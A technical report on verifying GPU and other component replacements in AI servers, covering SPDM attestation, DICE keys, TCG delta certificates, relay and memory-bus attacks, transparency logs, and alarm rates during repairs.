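A worn H100 can report a copied serial number, but a private key that never leaves the chip is much harder to copy. If GPU-1009 has such a key, the verifier can challenge the GPU directly, much as it challenges the TPM, and a worn card put in its place will fail the challenge. Recent data-center GPUs have these keys, but memory modules usually don't.

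### An SPDM exchange

The usual protocol for this challenge is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), from DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2022) lists PCIe cards, management controllers and CPUs among the parts that can use it. The side that sends the challenge is called the requester, and the part that replies is called the responder. In a server, the requester can run on the management controller or on the CPUs, and it passes the results to the verifier.

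An exchange with GPU-1009 would go like this:

1. The requester and the GPU agree on a protocol version, a set of features and a signature algorithm.
2. The requester asks for hashes of the GPU's certificate chains. If it already has a chain with the same hash, it can skip the next step.
3. It downloads the chain, which can be up to 64 KiB long and may arrive in pieces.
4. It checks every signature in the chain up to a root that the appraisal policy accepts.
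5. It sends a challenge that contains a new random number.
6. The GPU signs a reply with its private key. The signature covers the random number and the earlier messages, so a recording of an old exchange won't pass.
7. The requester checks the signature with the public key in the lowest certificate of the chain.
8. It asks for the GPU's firmware measurements, which the GPU signs together with another random number.
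9. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the maker's firmware should produce.

Steps 3 and 4 prove little without the challenge, because a counterfeit card could return a copy of a genuine certificate. The verifier needs reference values for the individual part in step 9. NSA Cybersecurity's *tcg component rim* describes a manifest format for parts such as graphics adapters and processors, with extensions for SPDM.

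Some parts that support SPDM cannot sign. DMTF allows a simple part to return unsigned measurements, which are no better as evidence than a serial number. Such a part needs no certificate, and DMTF leaves it to the requester's policy whether to accept it.

The verifier also has to get its challenge to the GPU. Sun proposes a design for OpenBMC, an open-source firmware for management controllers, that runs SPDM checks through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely. An operator could then check the GPUs without trusting the operating system. But the verifier should choose the challenge's random number. If the management controller chooses it, an attacker who controls the controller could replay an old response from the GPU.

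A part can hold up to eight certificate chains, in slots numbered 0 to 7, and all of them certify the same key. The maker fills slot 0 during manufacture. An owner can use any other slots the part has to install certificates signed by the owner's own authority. An operator could therefore sign a certificate for GPU-1009 when it accepts the repair, and rely on its own root for routine checks afterwards. Only slot 0 is compulsory, so a buyer who wants extra slots has to ask for them.

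### How DICE derives the keys

A part needs the same private key every time it starts. DICE, one of the roots of trust that the current platform certificate profile accepts, is one way to provide it.

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) summarizes the method. Each chip has a unique device secret (UDS). At startup, the hardware measures the first piece of firmware and combines that measurement with the secret to produce a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI). It passes the CDI to the firmware, which does the same for the next piece:

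- CDI 1 = F(UDS, hash of firmware 1)
- CDI 2 = F(CDI 1, hash of firmware 2)

F is a one-way function, so firmware 1 can't compute the device secret from its CDI. Each piece of firmware can use its own CDI to generate a key pair, and the same chip with the same firmware always produces the same keys. If someone alters firmware 2, CDI 2 changes, and the altered firmware can't produce the original firmware's key.

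This protects the key from bad firmware, but a component list would be hard to maintain if the GPU's identity changed with every routine update. SPDM addresses this with what DMTF calls the alias certificate model. A device certificate identifies the part and should stay the same for the part's whole life. The device key then signs further certificates inside the part, and the lowest of these, the alias certificate, can change when the firmware does. A component list should therefore record the GPU's key from the device certificate. If Dell recorded the alias key instead, the next firmware update would look like a replaced GPU.

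The device key can stay the same only if the firmware beneath it does. For a part's factory identity, the Trusted Computing Group requires that firmware to be either unchangeable or changeable only by the certificate's issuer. The manufacturer also has to certify the key, because the arithmetic alone proves only that some chip has a secret, not that NVIDIA made it. The group allows a second, local identity certified by a local issuer, similar to the owner's slots in SPDM. Its *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* maps the terms and certificate models of DICE and SPDM onto each other. The details are still changing, and a draft of version 1.2 of the group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) went out for public comment in July.

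Some parts can't generate a good key themselves, so the factory loads one generated elsewhere. DMTF warns that such a part is open to anyone until its key is loaded, so the factory and its supply chain have to be highly secure. A copy of the key could also survive outside the part, and the verifier couldn't detect it.

### Certificates in data-center GPUs

NVIDIA has given its data-center GPUs an identity of this kind since the H100. It burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key that chains to NVIDIA's own root. The server's manufacturer is not involved. A valid reply from one of the GPUs in the XE9680 shows that NVIDIA made the chip, regardless of who sold or installed the card.

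NVIDIA runs an online service that reports whether it has revoked a certificate, and publishes signed reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver. An operator can send the GPU's signed report to NVIDIA's cloud service for a verdict, or run checking software itself. Most of the work doesn't need NVIDIA at all:

| Check | Does the operator need NVIDIA's services? |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain up to NVIDIA's root | No, once it has the root certificate |
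| Signed reply to the challenge | No |
| GPU's key against a recorded key | No |
| Firmware measurements | Only to obtain the signed reference values, which it can store |
| Revocation | Yes, or a stored status reply that is still current |

The first three rows are enough just to identify the GPU in the socket. An operator on an isolated network mainly loses the ability to learn that NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. Revocation matters because identity certificates for parts may never expire. Most parts have no clock, so DMTF recommends validity dates from 1970 to 9999.

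NVIDIA built its checking tools for confidential computing, a mode in which the processors and GPUs shield a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. Many AI clusters don't use this mode, so an operator should find out before buying whether the GPUs will also answer a challenge in the ordinary mode or through the management controller.

The certificate may also lack the number that the operator cares about. DMTF recommends a field with the manufacturer, product and serial number, which a requester could match against other records. But for DICE, the Trusted Computing Group advises that a verifier should not take claims from the certificate's name fields, and many devices may even share the same name. Also, the key is in the GPU chip, while the number on the label belongs to the card, and a repair depot can move a chip to another card. Somebody therefore has to record that the card labeled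 GPU-1009 contains the chip with a certain key, and a delta certificate is a good place to do so.

Buyers of other makers' GPUs have to ask whether a particular accelerator has a certified key. Engineers from AMD and Intel contributed to DMTF's white paper, alongside people from NVIDIA, Dell, Lenovo and Google. The protocol therefore has support across the industry, but that isn't evidence that a given product has such a key. The buyer should also ask the maker who signs the certificate, how to check revocation, and whether the operator can do the check itself.

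### Other parts

| Part | Own key? | Who usually certifies it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes, in recent data-center models | GPU maker |
| CPU | Yes, in server models with confidential computing | Intel or AMD |
| Network card | In many recent models | Card maker |
| Drive | In some newer data-center models | Drive maker |
| Memory module | Usually not | Nobody |
| Power supply, fan, cable | Usually not | Nobody |

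NVIDIA's network products keep their certificate chain in SPDM slot 0, which DMTF reserves for the manufacturer (NVIDIA, 2025). The software that challenges the GPUs could probably challenge suitable network cards with few changes. Drives vary more. A self-encrypting drive always has a secret key, but it uses the key to encrypt data, and the operator can't assume that the drive will also sign a challenge.

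Server CPUs have certified keys for a different purpose: to show customers that a protected program is running on a genuine processor. AMD's guidance on its version, the VCEK certificate, is for developers who need to fetch one for a protected virtual machine. The key depends on the chip and its firmware versions, so a firmware update results in a new key and certificate.

Intel (2020) describes a similar scheme for SGX, its technology for protected areas of memory. Intel's root authority certifies two intermediate authorities, one for servers with a single processor and one for servers with several, and these sign the certificates for individual machines. The root certificate is valid until the end of 2049, the intermediate ones for about 15 years, and a machine's certificate for about seven. Intel publishes a revocation list for each of the three authorities, so an operator can download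 the lists and check certificates against them offline until the next update is due.

Every leaf certificate in Intel's scheme has the same name, "Intel SGX PCK Certificate". The platform provisioning ID, a 16-byte number in a certificate extension, distinguishes one machine from another. This ID stays the same even when a change in the firmware's security level changes the processor's signing key, so it would be more sensible to record the ID than the key for a CPU in a parts list.

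Memory modules are the largest gap. In the XE9680, memory modules and power supplies make up 38 of the 54 entries in the component list. The verifier could therefore challenge at most 16 parts directly, assuming suitable drives and some kind of root of trust on both large boards. Those 16 include all the expensive parts except the memory. For the 32 memory modules, the verifier has only self-reported numbers, which an attacker can rewrite on some modules, as in BadRAM.

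### Linking the platform certificate to the GPU's key

The original certificate for the XE9680 identifies its GPUs by model and serial number only. To use the GPUs' keys, an issuer has to include in each GPU's entry a reference to that GPU's key.

Version 1.1 of the platform certificate profile has a field that points to a part's own platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group intended the field for building certificate trees, but it suits GPUs poorly because every version 1.1 platform certificate must refer to the EK certificate of a TPM. An H100 has no TPM, and its identity certificate from NVIDIA is not a platform certificate. Under a strict reading of version 1.1, a certificate tree therefore ends at the last part that contains a TPM.

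Version 2.1 removes that obstacle, because the Trusted Computing Group now accepts DICE and other roots of trust alongside the TPM. NVIDIA could issue a platform certificate for a GPU or for a whole baseboard. It doesn't have to, though, because the 2.x traits let Dell link directly to the identity certificate that the GPU already has. The definitions that NSA Cybersecurity reproduces allow this in three ways:

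| Trait | What the entry contains | If NVIDIA reissues the GPU's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate reference | A hash of the certificate's signature, or its issuer and serial number | The reference no longer matches |
| Whole certificate | The text of the certificate | The text no longer matches, but the key does |
| Public key | The key alone | Nothing changes |

The public key is the most robust choice for repairs. It doesn't identify the GPU's manufacturer, but the verifier gets that from the certificate chain the GPU returns.

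Consider the first delta certificate again, in which Dell removed GPU-1004 and added GPU-1009. Suppose the technician ran an SPDM exchange with the new GPU before leaving, and Dell put its public key into the "added" entry next to the serial number. The verifier's later checks would come out like this:

| What is in the socket | Serial number check | Key check |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-1009 | Passes | Passes |
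| Another H100 that reports GPU-1009 | Passes | Fails |
| GPU-1004, put back | Fails | Fails |
| GPU-1009 with altered firmware | Passes | Key passes, measurements fail |
| Something that forwards the challenge to GPU-1009 elsewhere | Passes | Passes |

The second row shows the main gain. In the third, GPU-1004 can still prove that it is a genuine H100, and NVIDIA has no reason to revoke its certificate just because it left this server. The GPU fails when the verifier compares its key with the component list, so a verifier that checks only whether NVIDIA made the GPU would accept it. The fourth row assumes that the firmware doing the measuring is intact.

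The seven original GPUs would still have no keys on record. The easiest fix is for the operator to challenge all eight GPUs on the day of delivery and store the keys itself. This lets the operator detect any later change, but doesn't show that Dell fitted those GPUs. If the operator needs to convince someone else, Dell could also sign a delta certificate with a "modified" entry for each GPU.

### How Intel registers a replaced processor

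Intel already runs a system in which a replacement processor uses its own key to join an existing multiprocessor server. The system covers only processors, but Intel has had to solve much the same problem that delta certificates address.

When a server has two CPUs, SGX has to protect memory across both, so the processors need shared keys, which they set up when the server first starts. The server then sends a signed description of itself to Intel's registration service. If the processors are genuine, Intel registers the server as one platform and includes a platform instance ID in the certificates it issues for that server.

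Suppose CPU-3002 fails in the XE9680 and a technician replaces it with CPU-3003. If the platform allows additions and the operator subscribes to the service, the operator can send Intel a request to add the new processor. Intel returns a membership certificate for it, the remaining processor can then share the platform's keys with it, and the platform keeps its identity. Two flags in the platform's certificate show whether the platform can accept added processors and whether Intel has stored its root keys, which the request may depend on. If the processor can't be added, the operator has to reset the keys and register the server again as a new platform.

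The two routes closely match the two ways of recording other repairs. Adding a processor is like issuing a delta certificate, and registering again is like issuing a new platform certificate after the TPM changes.

Intel's system is stricter than a delta certificate because the new processor has to take part with its own key, so neither a typing error nor a false label can put a nonexistent processor on the record. Having a single issuer also prevents forks and missing links. However, every such repair depends on one company's online service, and perhaps on that company storing the machine's keys.

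However, the platform's certificate doesn't list the individual processors, so a verifier reading it after the repair couldn't tell that CPU-3003 had replaced CPU-3002. Intel can confirm that the new processor is genuine, but its check doesn't establish whether the server's owner approved the swap, which is left to the verifier's policy.

An issuer could refuse to sign a delta certificate for a GPU until the GPU has sent a fresh SPDM reply to a random number the issuer chose. Version 1.1 of the profile neither requires nor forbids this, and the extra step seems well worth it for a part as expensive as an H100.

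### Relays and extracted keys

The random number in a challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old reply, but not from fetching a new one. Suppose someone has taken GPU-1009 to another building and left a lesser card in its place. Software on the XE9680 can forward the verifier's challenge over the network to the real GPU-1009 and return the signed reply. The signature is valid because it doesn't depend on where the GPU is.

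Timing is a weak defense. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a GPU 10 km away adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to the round trip, and the time a GPU takes to sign may vary by more than that. Some other measures make a relay harder:

- If the management controller sends the challenge over its own wiring to the GPU sockets, an attacker has to tamper with hardware or with the controller, since altering the operating system is no longer enough.
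- An operator that challenges its whole fleet at once can look for the same key in two servers. This catches a GPU that is doing duty for two sockets, but not one that has left the fleet.
- SPDM lets the two sides agree on keys for an encrypted session. If the server sends its actual work through that session, the work has to reach GPU-1009, and a relay would have to carry all the traffic of a working GPU instead of a few kilobytes.

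None of these proves a location outright. DMTF explicitly leaves the limitations of the physical links out of its assessment of threats to SPDM.

The other risk is that someone has extracted the key. Anyone who has GPU-1009's private key can impersonate it from an ordinary computer. The maker can revoke the certificate, but only if it learns of the theft. One way to steal the key is through the software inside the part. DMTF acknowledges that SPDM can't detect an attacker who compromises the code it relies on.

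Physical attacks also threaten these proofs of identity, and they became much cheaper in the autumn of 2025, when academic researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three attacks used a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard to observe or redirect the processor's encrypted traffic. One such board cost about $50, and the most expensive setup cost around $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign reports about themselves, which let the researchers sign false reports that verified as genuine. TEE.fail also showed that false processor reports can undermine the protections around NVIDIA's GPUs, so that AI work runs unprotected while the checks still pass.

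Intel and AMD replied that their protections aren't designed to stop attacks of this kind, which need physical access to the machine. NVIDIA likewise pointed to physical security as part of the defense. That may be good enough for a cloud customer worried about remote hackers, but it is less reassuring when a server is under repair, because a technician who replaces a memory module has the access these attacks require.

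The researchers did not extract a GPU's own identity key, and getting one out of an H100 would probably be much harder than watching a memory bus. For most operators, a challenge to the GPU therefore remains far better evidence than a serial number. But the attacks went through the memory slots, where the parts have no keys for a verifier to challenge. An operator that relies on its processors' signed reports should have someone inspect those slots after a repair, because an added circuit board doesn't appear in any inventory.

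## How a verifier tells an authorized replacement from a substituted part

A GPU can prove that NVIDIA made it even if nobody authorized its installation in the server. For example, a technician could remove GPU-1009 from the XE9680, sell it, and install a worn but genuine H100 from an old cluster without approval.

A verifier needs different evidence to detect a counterfeit part than to detect an unapproved swap. A part's signed reply to a challenge can show who made it, but the verifier has to rely on people and their records to learn whether someone approved the swap. Descriptions of platform certificates often treat the two as one problem. The NSA lists counterfeit components, swapped components and unauthorized changes together as things a platform certificate can detect, and the Trusted Computing Group's slides list "counterfeit and substitution detection" as a single benefit.

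### Genuine or not, approved or not

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Dell replaces the failed GPU-1004 with GPU-1009 under a repair order | A technician fits a worn H100 and sells GPU-1009 |
| Not genuine | The operator's staff fit a memory module from their regular reseller, and it turns out to be counterfeit | Someone fits a cheap memory module programmed to report the serial number MEM-5033 |

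The right-hand column shows two substituted parts and the left-hand column shows two authorized replacements, although the counterfeit module still has to be removed.

If an approved replacement turns out to be counterfeit, the problem is in purchasing, and the operator should look for other parts from the same batch. If the part is genuine but nobody approved the replacement, the problem is access to the servers, and the operator should check the others that the same technician opened.

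### What a signature on a delta certificate adds

When Dell signs a delta certificate that adds GPU-1009, the verifier has a named company to hold responsible for that statement. The verifier accepts the statement only if Dell is a trusted signer under its appraisal policy, which the Trusted Computing Group allows the relying party to supply.

A draft for public comment, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), describes appraisal as working out "who said what" about a machine at a point in time. The verifier can hold the same claim several times, once for each party that made it, and it keeps authentic claims even when nothing corroborates them. For the XE9680, it might store these separately:

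- The server reports GPU-1009.
- Dell has signed that GPU-1009 replaced GPU-1004.
- The operator's repair system has an order for one GPU.

Recording each party's claims separately is better than storing a single "pass", because an investigator can later remove one party's claims and see what remains. An investigator who learns that someone stole Dell's signing key, for example, still has the server's report and the repair order.

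Trust should also depend on the kind of change. An operator might accept a delta certificate from a local repair company for a memory module but not for a GPU. Version 1.1 has no delta certificate field that limits which parts the issuer may change, so the verifier has to keep its own table of issuers and permitted changes. Two verifiers with different tables can both correctly reach different verdicts on the same delta certificate.

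### Who should sign

| Issuer | What it is well placed to confirm | Main weakness | Sensible limit in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The origin of its own spares and the work of its own technicians | Depends on the customer's account of parts the customer installed | Any part its technicians fitted |
| Integrator | What it changed before delivery | Rarely present for later repairs | Changes before the delivery date |
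| Data-center operator | Repair orders, spare stock and who entered the building | Vouches for its own staff | Customer-replaceable parts, or every part if the operator is also the verifier |
| Independent repairer | Which part its technician fitted | Spares from mixed sources, and perhaps poor protection of its signing key | Named types of part, with an order from the operator |

When a manufacturer's own technician fits an expensive part, the manufacturer is the strongest issuer. In the 2022 demonstration that Diamond and colleagues describe, Dell signed the new component list with the same high-assurance certificate authority that had signed the factory record, so a verifier needed no other root key.

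The operator is the natural issuer of delta certificates for routine repairs because it ordered the work. Its signature is enough if the operator only wants to track its own servers, but the signature is weaker evidence for an outside verifier that has reason to suspect the operator.

Independent repairers need the tightest limits. One threat that Diamond and colleagues take from US government guidance is a false front company that poses as a legitimate supplier to insert malicious components. A front company can get a valid certificate in its own name, so the operator should check a repair company before adding it to the policy. The operator should also remove the company from the policy when its contract ends.

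Each additional issuer also adds a root key that the verifier must manage. *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023), a vendor's white paper, warns that verifiers will need large databases of roots, with little guidance on which to trust. This burden is real for an operator with servers from four manufacturers and repairs by ten contractors, though the vendor has an interest in stressing it because it sells services.

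One organization can collect everyone else's statements and sign the result. The Trusted Computing Group describes a similar arrangement for manifests, in which the top-level supplier copies values from its component suppliers and signs the combined document. Verifiers then need only one root key, but they must trust the supplier to copy correctly, and the supplier must reissue the document more often. An operator could do this for repairs by checking each contractor's report and signing the delta itself. An outside verifier could then check the contractor's own signature only if the operator had kept the report and could produce it.

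### A decision procedure

The Trusted Computing Group doesn't define a procedure for telling an authorized replacement from a substituted part. The procedure below uses five kinds of evidence: the chain of delta certificates, the part's cryptographic reply, the repair ticket, the spare's purchase record, and what happened to the removed part.

1. Rebuild the current component list from the chain, and confirm from a source other than the server that the chain is complete.
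2. Compare the list with the inventory. For each part that someone has replaced, whether or not a delta records it, continue with the steps below.
3. Challenge the new part, if it has a key. Check that its manufacturer certified the key and that the key matches any key in the delta.
4. Find the repair ticket. It has to cover this server and this type of part, and someone has to have opened it before the swap.
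5. Find the spare in the purchase records. The serial number should be in a delivery from an approved supplier, and the spare should have left the stockroom for this repair.
6. Find the removed part. It should be in the stockroom, on its way to the supplier under a return number, or on a destruction record.
7. Look up the combination in the table of verdicts.

In the laptop setup that Diamond and colleagues built, management software detects a failed check, and an administrator can respond by creating a delta certificate for an authorized change. If the administrator creates it only to clear the alarm, the delta certifies whatever is in the machine. The timing in step 4 guards against this, because a ticket opened before the swap shows that someone wanted the repair for another reason.

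A missing record is weaker evidence of substitution than a contradictory one. If the operator can't find an invoice for GPU-1009, someone may have misfiled it. But if the supplier's records show that GPU-1009 went to a different customer, at least one record is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

| Delta | Part's reply | Ticket and purchase record | Removed part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
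| From a trusted issuer | Matches the recorded key | Both match | Found | Authorized replacement |
| From a trusted issuer | Part has no key | Both match | Found | Authorized replacement, but only records support its identity |
| From a trusted issuer | Matches the recorded key | Both match | Missing | Authorized replacement, with a separate search for the old part |
| From a trusted issuer | No valid manufacturer's certificate | Both match | Found | Approved swap, but the part is probably not genuine, so remove it |
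| From a trusted issuer | Genuine, but a different key | Any | Any | Substituted part, once the issuer confirms the recorded key |
| From a trusted issuer | Matches the recorded key | Neither exists | Missing | Unresolved: the issuer may have made a mistake, or someone may have misused its key |
| From an issuer outside the policy | Genuine | Both match | Found | Unresolved until a trusted issuer inspects the part and signs |
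| None | Genuine | Both match | Found | Unresolved: the delta is probably late |
| None | Genuine | Neither exists | Missing | Unresolved, then a substituted part if everyone who could have approved it denies doing so |
| None | No valid manufacturer's certificate | Neither exists | Missing | The same, but isolate the server at once |

The verifier needs an "unresolved" verdict, with its own deadline and a person responsible for it. Otherwise staff will feel pressure to pass every unclear case. Diamond and colleagues' system could automatically open an incident record for the affected machine, and in their example an analyst recommended taking the machine out of service. For an eight-GPU server, an operator might prefer to restrict it to less sensitive work until someone settles the case.

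A verifier can rarely prove directly that nobody approved a swap. It can only check with everyone the policy allows to approve one, which is easier if the policy names few people. By contrast, a key mismatch shows that the GPU in the socket is not the one in the approved record.

Five matching records are also weaker evidence if one technician created them all. The procedure works best when the operator's service desk opens the ticket, the purchasing department records the spare, and the depot confirms the return. A dishonest technician would then need help from several people or access to several systems to forge the records. HP's TamperLock, which Diamond and colleagues tested on laptops, adds another independent record by using a sensor to detect when someone removes the cover and storing the event on the machine. On a server with a similar sensor, an opening with no matching ticket would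 deserve attention even if every part matched.

### Late deltas, honest mistakes and stolen keys

If the technician fits GPU-1009 on Monday and Dell signs the delta on Thursday, the server contains a part that isn't on its list for three days. Signing the delta in advance would break the Trusted Computing Group's 2020 rule that the issuer must verify that the delta adequately represents the change. The operator can instead reserve the spare by putting GPU-1009's serial number in the ticket on Sunday. The verifier can then admit the server temporarily if it finds exactly that GPU, and withdraw permission if no delta arrives by the deadline.

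A technician can also unknowingly sign for a counterfeit. Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that buys servers from a reseller it has used before and installs them with the reseller's technicians. The new servers are 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to unfamiliar addresses abroad. The reseller investigates and finds counterfeit components in the servers and in its own warehouse.

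If an operator unknowingly buys counterfeit parts, the ticket, purchase record and delta certificate could all match, because everyone who wrote them believed the parts were genuine. For a GPU model that ships with a certified key, the first challenge to that key would expose the fraud. For a memory module without a key, the operator has to rely on performance tests, physical inspection or a warning from the supplier. Once the fraud is discovered, the operator can search the delta certificates for every other part from the same source.

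A stolen signing key is harder to deal with. A thief with a trusted repairer's key can produce a validly signed delta that removes GPU-1001 and adds a worn H100. The verifier should still report "unresolved" because the ticket is missing. The next honest repair may also expose the forgery. If the issuer of the new delta works from the operator's own register of certificates, that delta will have the same base as the forged one, and the chain will fork.

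Once a repairer discovers that its signing key was stolen, it has to decide how much to revoke. The Trusted Computing Group notes that revoking a signer's certificate also revokes every manifest the signer issued with that key, which may be undesirable. The same applies to deltas. If a repairer signed 3,000 deltas with one key and a thief forged five more, revoking the key's certificate would invalidate all 3,005. Revoking only the forgeries would keep the other 3,000 valid, but the repairer may not know how many forgeries exist.

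Verifiers can't rely on the dates in the delta certificates, because a thief who has the repairer's signing key can write any date. If an independent service had recorded when it first received each delta, verifiers could keep accepting those it received before the theft. Without such a service, the repairer has to compare every delta with its ticket and sign the genuine ones again. If the repairer changed keys every month, it would have only about 250 deltas to check.

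### A delta that someone withholds

In September 2026, a month after Dell replaced GPU-1004 with GPU-1009, the complete record for the XE9680 consists of platform certificate 70001 and delta certificate 80001. Suppose an employee sells GPU-1009, reinstalls GPU-1004, and deletes the delta certificate from the server. The server still starts normally because GPU-1004 fails only under heavy load.

A verifier that gets its certificates from the server now receives only certificate 70001, whose component list is out of date. Every check still passes. The signature is valid, the TPM passes its challenge, all eight GPU serial numbers match, and GPU-1004 can prove that it is a genuine H100.

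The verifier cannot tell from the chain alone whether a later certificate is missing, because it would receive exactly the same file if Dell had never repaired the server. A longer chain has the same problem, since its last certificate contains no information about certificates that an issuer signs later.

The verifier gets no warning from the expiry dates either, because both certificates expire on February 28, 2046. A revocation list normally includes the date when the next one is due, but a platform certificate has no such date. Checking for revocation doesn't help, because Dell has no reason to revoke certificate 70001 after an ordinary repair.

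The verifier therefore needs information from outside the chain. The simplest source is its own records of past checks. If it stored delta 80001 in August, a shorter chain in September is a clear warning. The Trusted Computing Group mentions that a series of past appraisals could reveal inconsistencies in a machine. This works for an operator that checks its own servers regularly, but not for a buyer checking a used server for the first time.

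A verifier without that history could ask every issuer its policy accepts whether it has signed anything newer for SRV-0417. It would have to ask them all because any of them might have signed the latest delta. This is manageable with two issuers but not with forty, some of which may have closed.

A verifier could use a registry to find a server's newest certificate. Each issuer would send its deltas to the registry, which would sign a short statement such as "on September 14, the newest certificate for SRV-0417 is 80001". If the policy accepted only statements less than a day old, nobody could hide a registered delta for more than a day. The issuer would have to register the delta, because an employee trying to hide it would not. The manufacturer could include the registry's address in the original certificate, where nobody could remove it without invalidating the signature.

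### One serial number in two servers

Suppose GPU-1009 is on the component lists of both SRV-0417 and SRV-0522. Each list matches its own server's inventory, so a verifier that checks one server at a time finds nothing wrong. An index of every part in the fleet shows the duplicate.

Diamond and colleagues' asset database did not allow two machines to share an identifier. This rule is reasonable for whole machines but poor for parts, since the second server may have the real GPU-1009 while the first has a substitute with the same identifier. It's safer to keep both entries and mark them as unresolved. The index should also combine the manufacturer, part type and serial number, because two manufacturers can use the same serial number for different products.

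The operator can then challenge both GPUs at about the same time:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only one server still reports GPU-1009 | Someone moved the card, and the old server's list is out of date | Issue the missing "removed" entry |
| Both reply, with different keys | One card has a false or mistyped serial number | Compare the keys with the recorded one |
| Both reply, with the same key | One server forwards the challenge to the other, or someone has copied the key | Isolate both servers and inspect the sockets |
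| Neither can reply | The evidence is only the reported numbers | Inspect both cards and trace their purchase records |

If the two servers belong to different companies, neither company's index will reveal the duplicate. The GPU maker is well placed to run a wider index, because it assigned the serial numbers and can also identify any it never issued.

### Logs and registries

| Case | What settles it | Is a shared log or registry needed? |
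|---|---|---|
| Late delta | An earlier ticket and a deadline | No |
| Counterfeit that someone signed for in good faith | The part's reply, or an inspection | No, but it makes a recall faster |
| Stolen signing key | Tickets, and independent records of when each delta first appeared | Yes, to keep honest deltas without signing them again |
| Withheld delta | A trustworthy statement of the newest certificate | Yes, unless the verifier has its own complete history |
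| Duplicate serial number | An index of parts across servers | Yes |

"Shared" can mean shared within one company. An internal database can be enough for an operator that runs its own verifier, if the technicians who replace parts can't edit it. A log used by several companies becomes more important when they trade servers or parts, or when whoever runs the verifier doesn't want to rely on the operator's database.

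Version 1.1 of the platform certificate profile doesn't define such a log, and the Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 doesn't mention one. The closest design in the group's work is the endorsement service in its 2026 draft. Suppliers send their endorsements to the service, and verifiers either query it or subscribe to updates. A subscription would bring delta 80001 directly to the verifier, so deleting the copy on the server wouldn't hide it. But the group proposes the service mainly to keep verifiers synchronized and to supply them with endorsements when an endorser is offline. The draft doesn't explain how a verifier would detect that the service had omitted an endorsement.

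Certificate Transparency addresses that problem for website certificates. In 2011, attackers used a Dutch certificate authority to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. Engineers at Google then designed public logs where anyone can add a certificate but nobody can secretly remove one. Major browsers now reject public website certificates that lack proof of submission to such logs.

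Each log is a Merkle tree. The log operator hashes every entry, hashes those results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which the operator signs. Changing any entry would change the final hash. To prove that one entry is in the log, the operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree, so the proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

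These proofs would give repairers the independent dates they need after a key theft. They don't expose withheld deltas by themselves, because a proof that 80001 is in the log doesn't show that it is the newest entry for SRV-0417. Somebody still has to search the whole log for later entries for that server.

Key transparency systems, which some messaging services use, are a closer fit. They organize entries by account, so a user's phone can look up a contact and get the current encryption key, with proof that the key matches the signed directory. A directory organized by server serial number could return the newest certificate in the same way.

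SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies logs to supply chains. An issuer signs a statement about a product and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The issuer attaches the receipt to the statement, and a verifier can check both offline. A delta certificate could serve as the statement, but the verifier would still need a lookup service to learn whether a newer delta certificate exists.

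In all these systems, a log operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so independent parties have to compare the signed hashes they receive. Even a complete log shows only the changes that issuers have declared, so the verifier still has to compare the resulting component list with the machine to look for unrecorded swaps.

Confidentiality is a practical obstacle to a public log of deltas, which would reveal how many GPUs an operator has and how often they fail. Publishing only a hash of each delta would hide most of this if the issuer added a random value before hashing, so that nobody could guess the contents. But two deltas for the same GPU would then have unrelated hashes, so nobody could use the log to find duplicate serial numbers. A restricted registry run by the manufacturer or an industry body may be more realistic.

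### How late paperwork produces false alarms

Even a good procedure can fail if most of its alarms come from ordinary repairs. Suppose, for illustration, that a large fleet has 200 approved GPU replacements and one unapproved swap each month. The verifier checks every server once a day and raises an alarm for any GPU that isn't on the current list. The unapproved GPU reports its own serial number, so it always causes an alarm.

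If *A* is the number of approved replacements, *U* the number of unapproved swaps, and *f* the fraction of approved replacements that cause an alarm, then:

Share of alarms that are real = *U* / (*U* + *A* × *f*)

An approved replacement causes an alarm if the daily check happens after the repair but before the delta certificate arrives. If repairs finish at random times, a six-hour delay has a one in four chance of causing an alarm, and a delay of a day or more always causes one.

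| Time from repair to delta | False alarms per month | Real alarms per month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 day | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 hours | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 hour | About 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Delta arrives before the server restarts | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Shortening the delay from two weeks to one day clears false alarms sooner, reducing the number open at any time from about 90 to about three, few enough that staff can reasonably investigate each one. It doesn't prevent any false alarms, because the daily check still catches every repair first.

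The operator can also give each mismatch a grace period before the verifier raises an alarm. If 95% of deltas arrive within that period, only 10 approved replacements cause alarms, and 1 alarm in 11 is real. If 99% arrive in time, 1 in 3 is real. However, a thief has the whole grace period before anyone investigates. Faster paperwork shortens that delay, because an operator that normally receives deltas within hours can set the grace period at one day instead of two weeks.

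Repair tickets let the verifier sort alerts before the delta certificates arrive. If 98% of approved replacements have a matching ticket from before the repair, the verifier can put those in a low-priority queue. The urgent queue then has four false alarms and one real alarm each month, even if every delta is two weeks late. But a GPU theft during a genuine repair would also have a matching ticket, so the operator still has to check the low-priority queue when the deltas arrive.

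The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common unapproved swaps are, which is hard to measure because successful ones go unnoticed. If there were one a year instead of one a month, only about 1% of alarms would be real, even with a one-hour delay. An operator that expects few unapproved swaps therefore has the most reason to require the signed delta before returning a repaired server to service. If the issuer can't sign that quickly, a temporary exception for the exact serial number in the ticket would serve the same purpose.

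## How much repair AI data centers do, and what recording it would take

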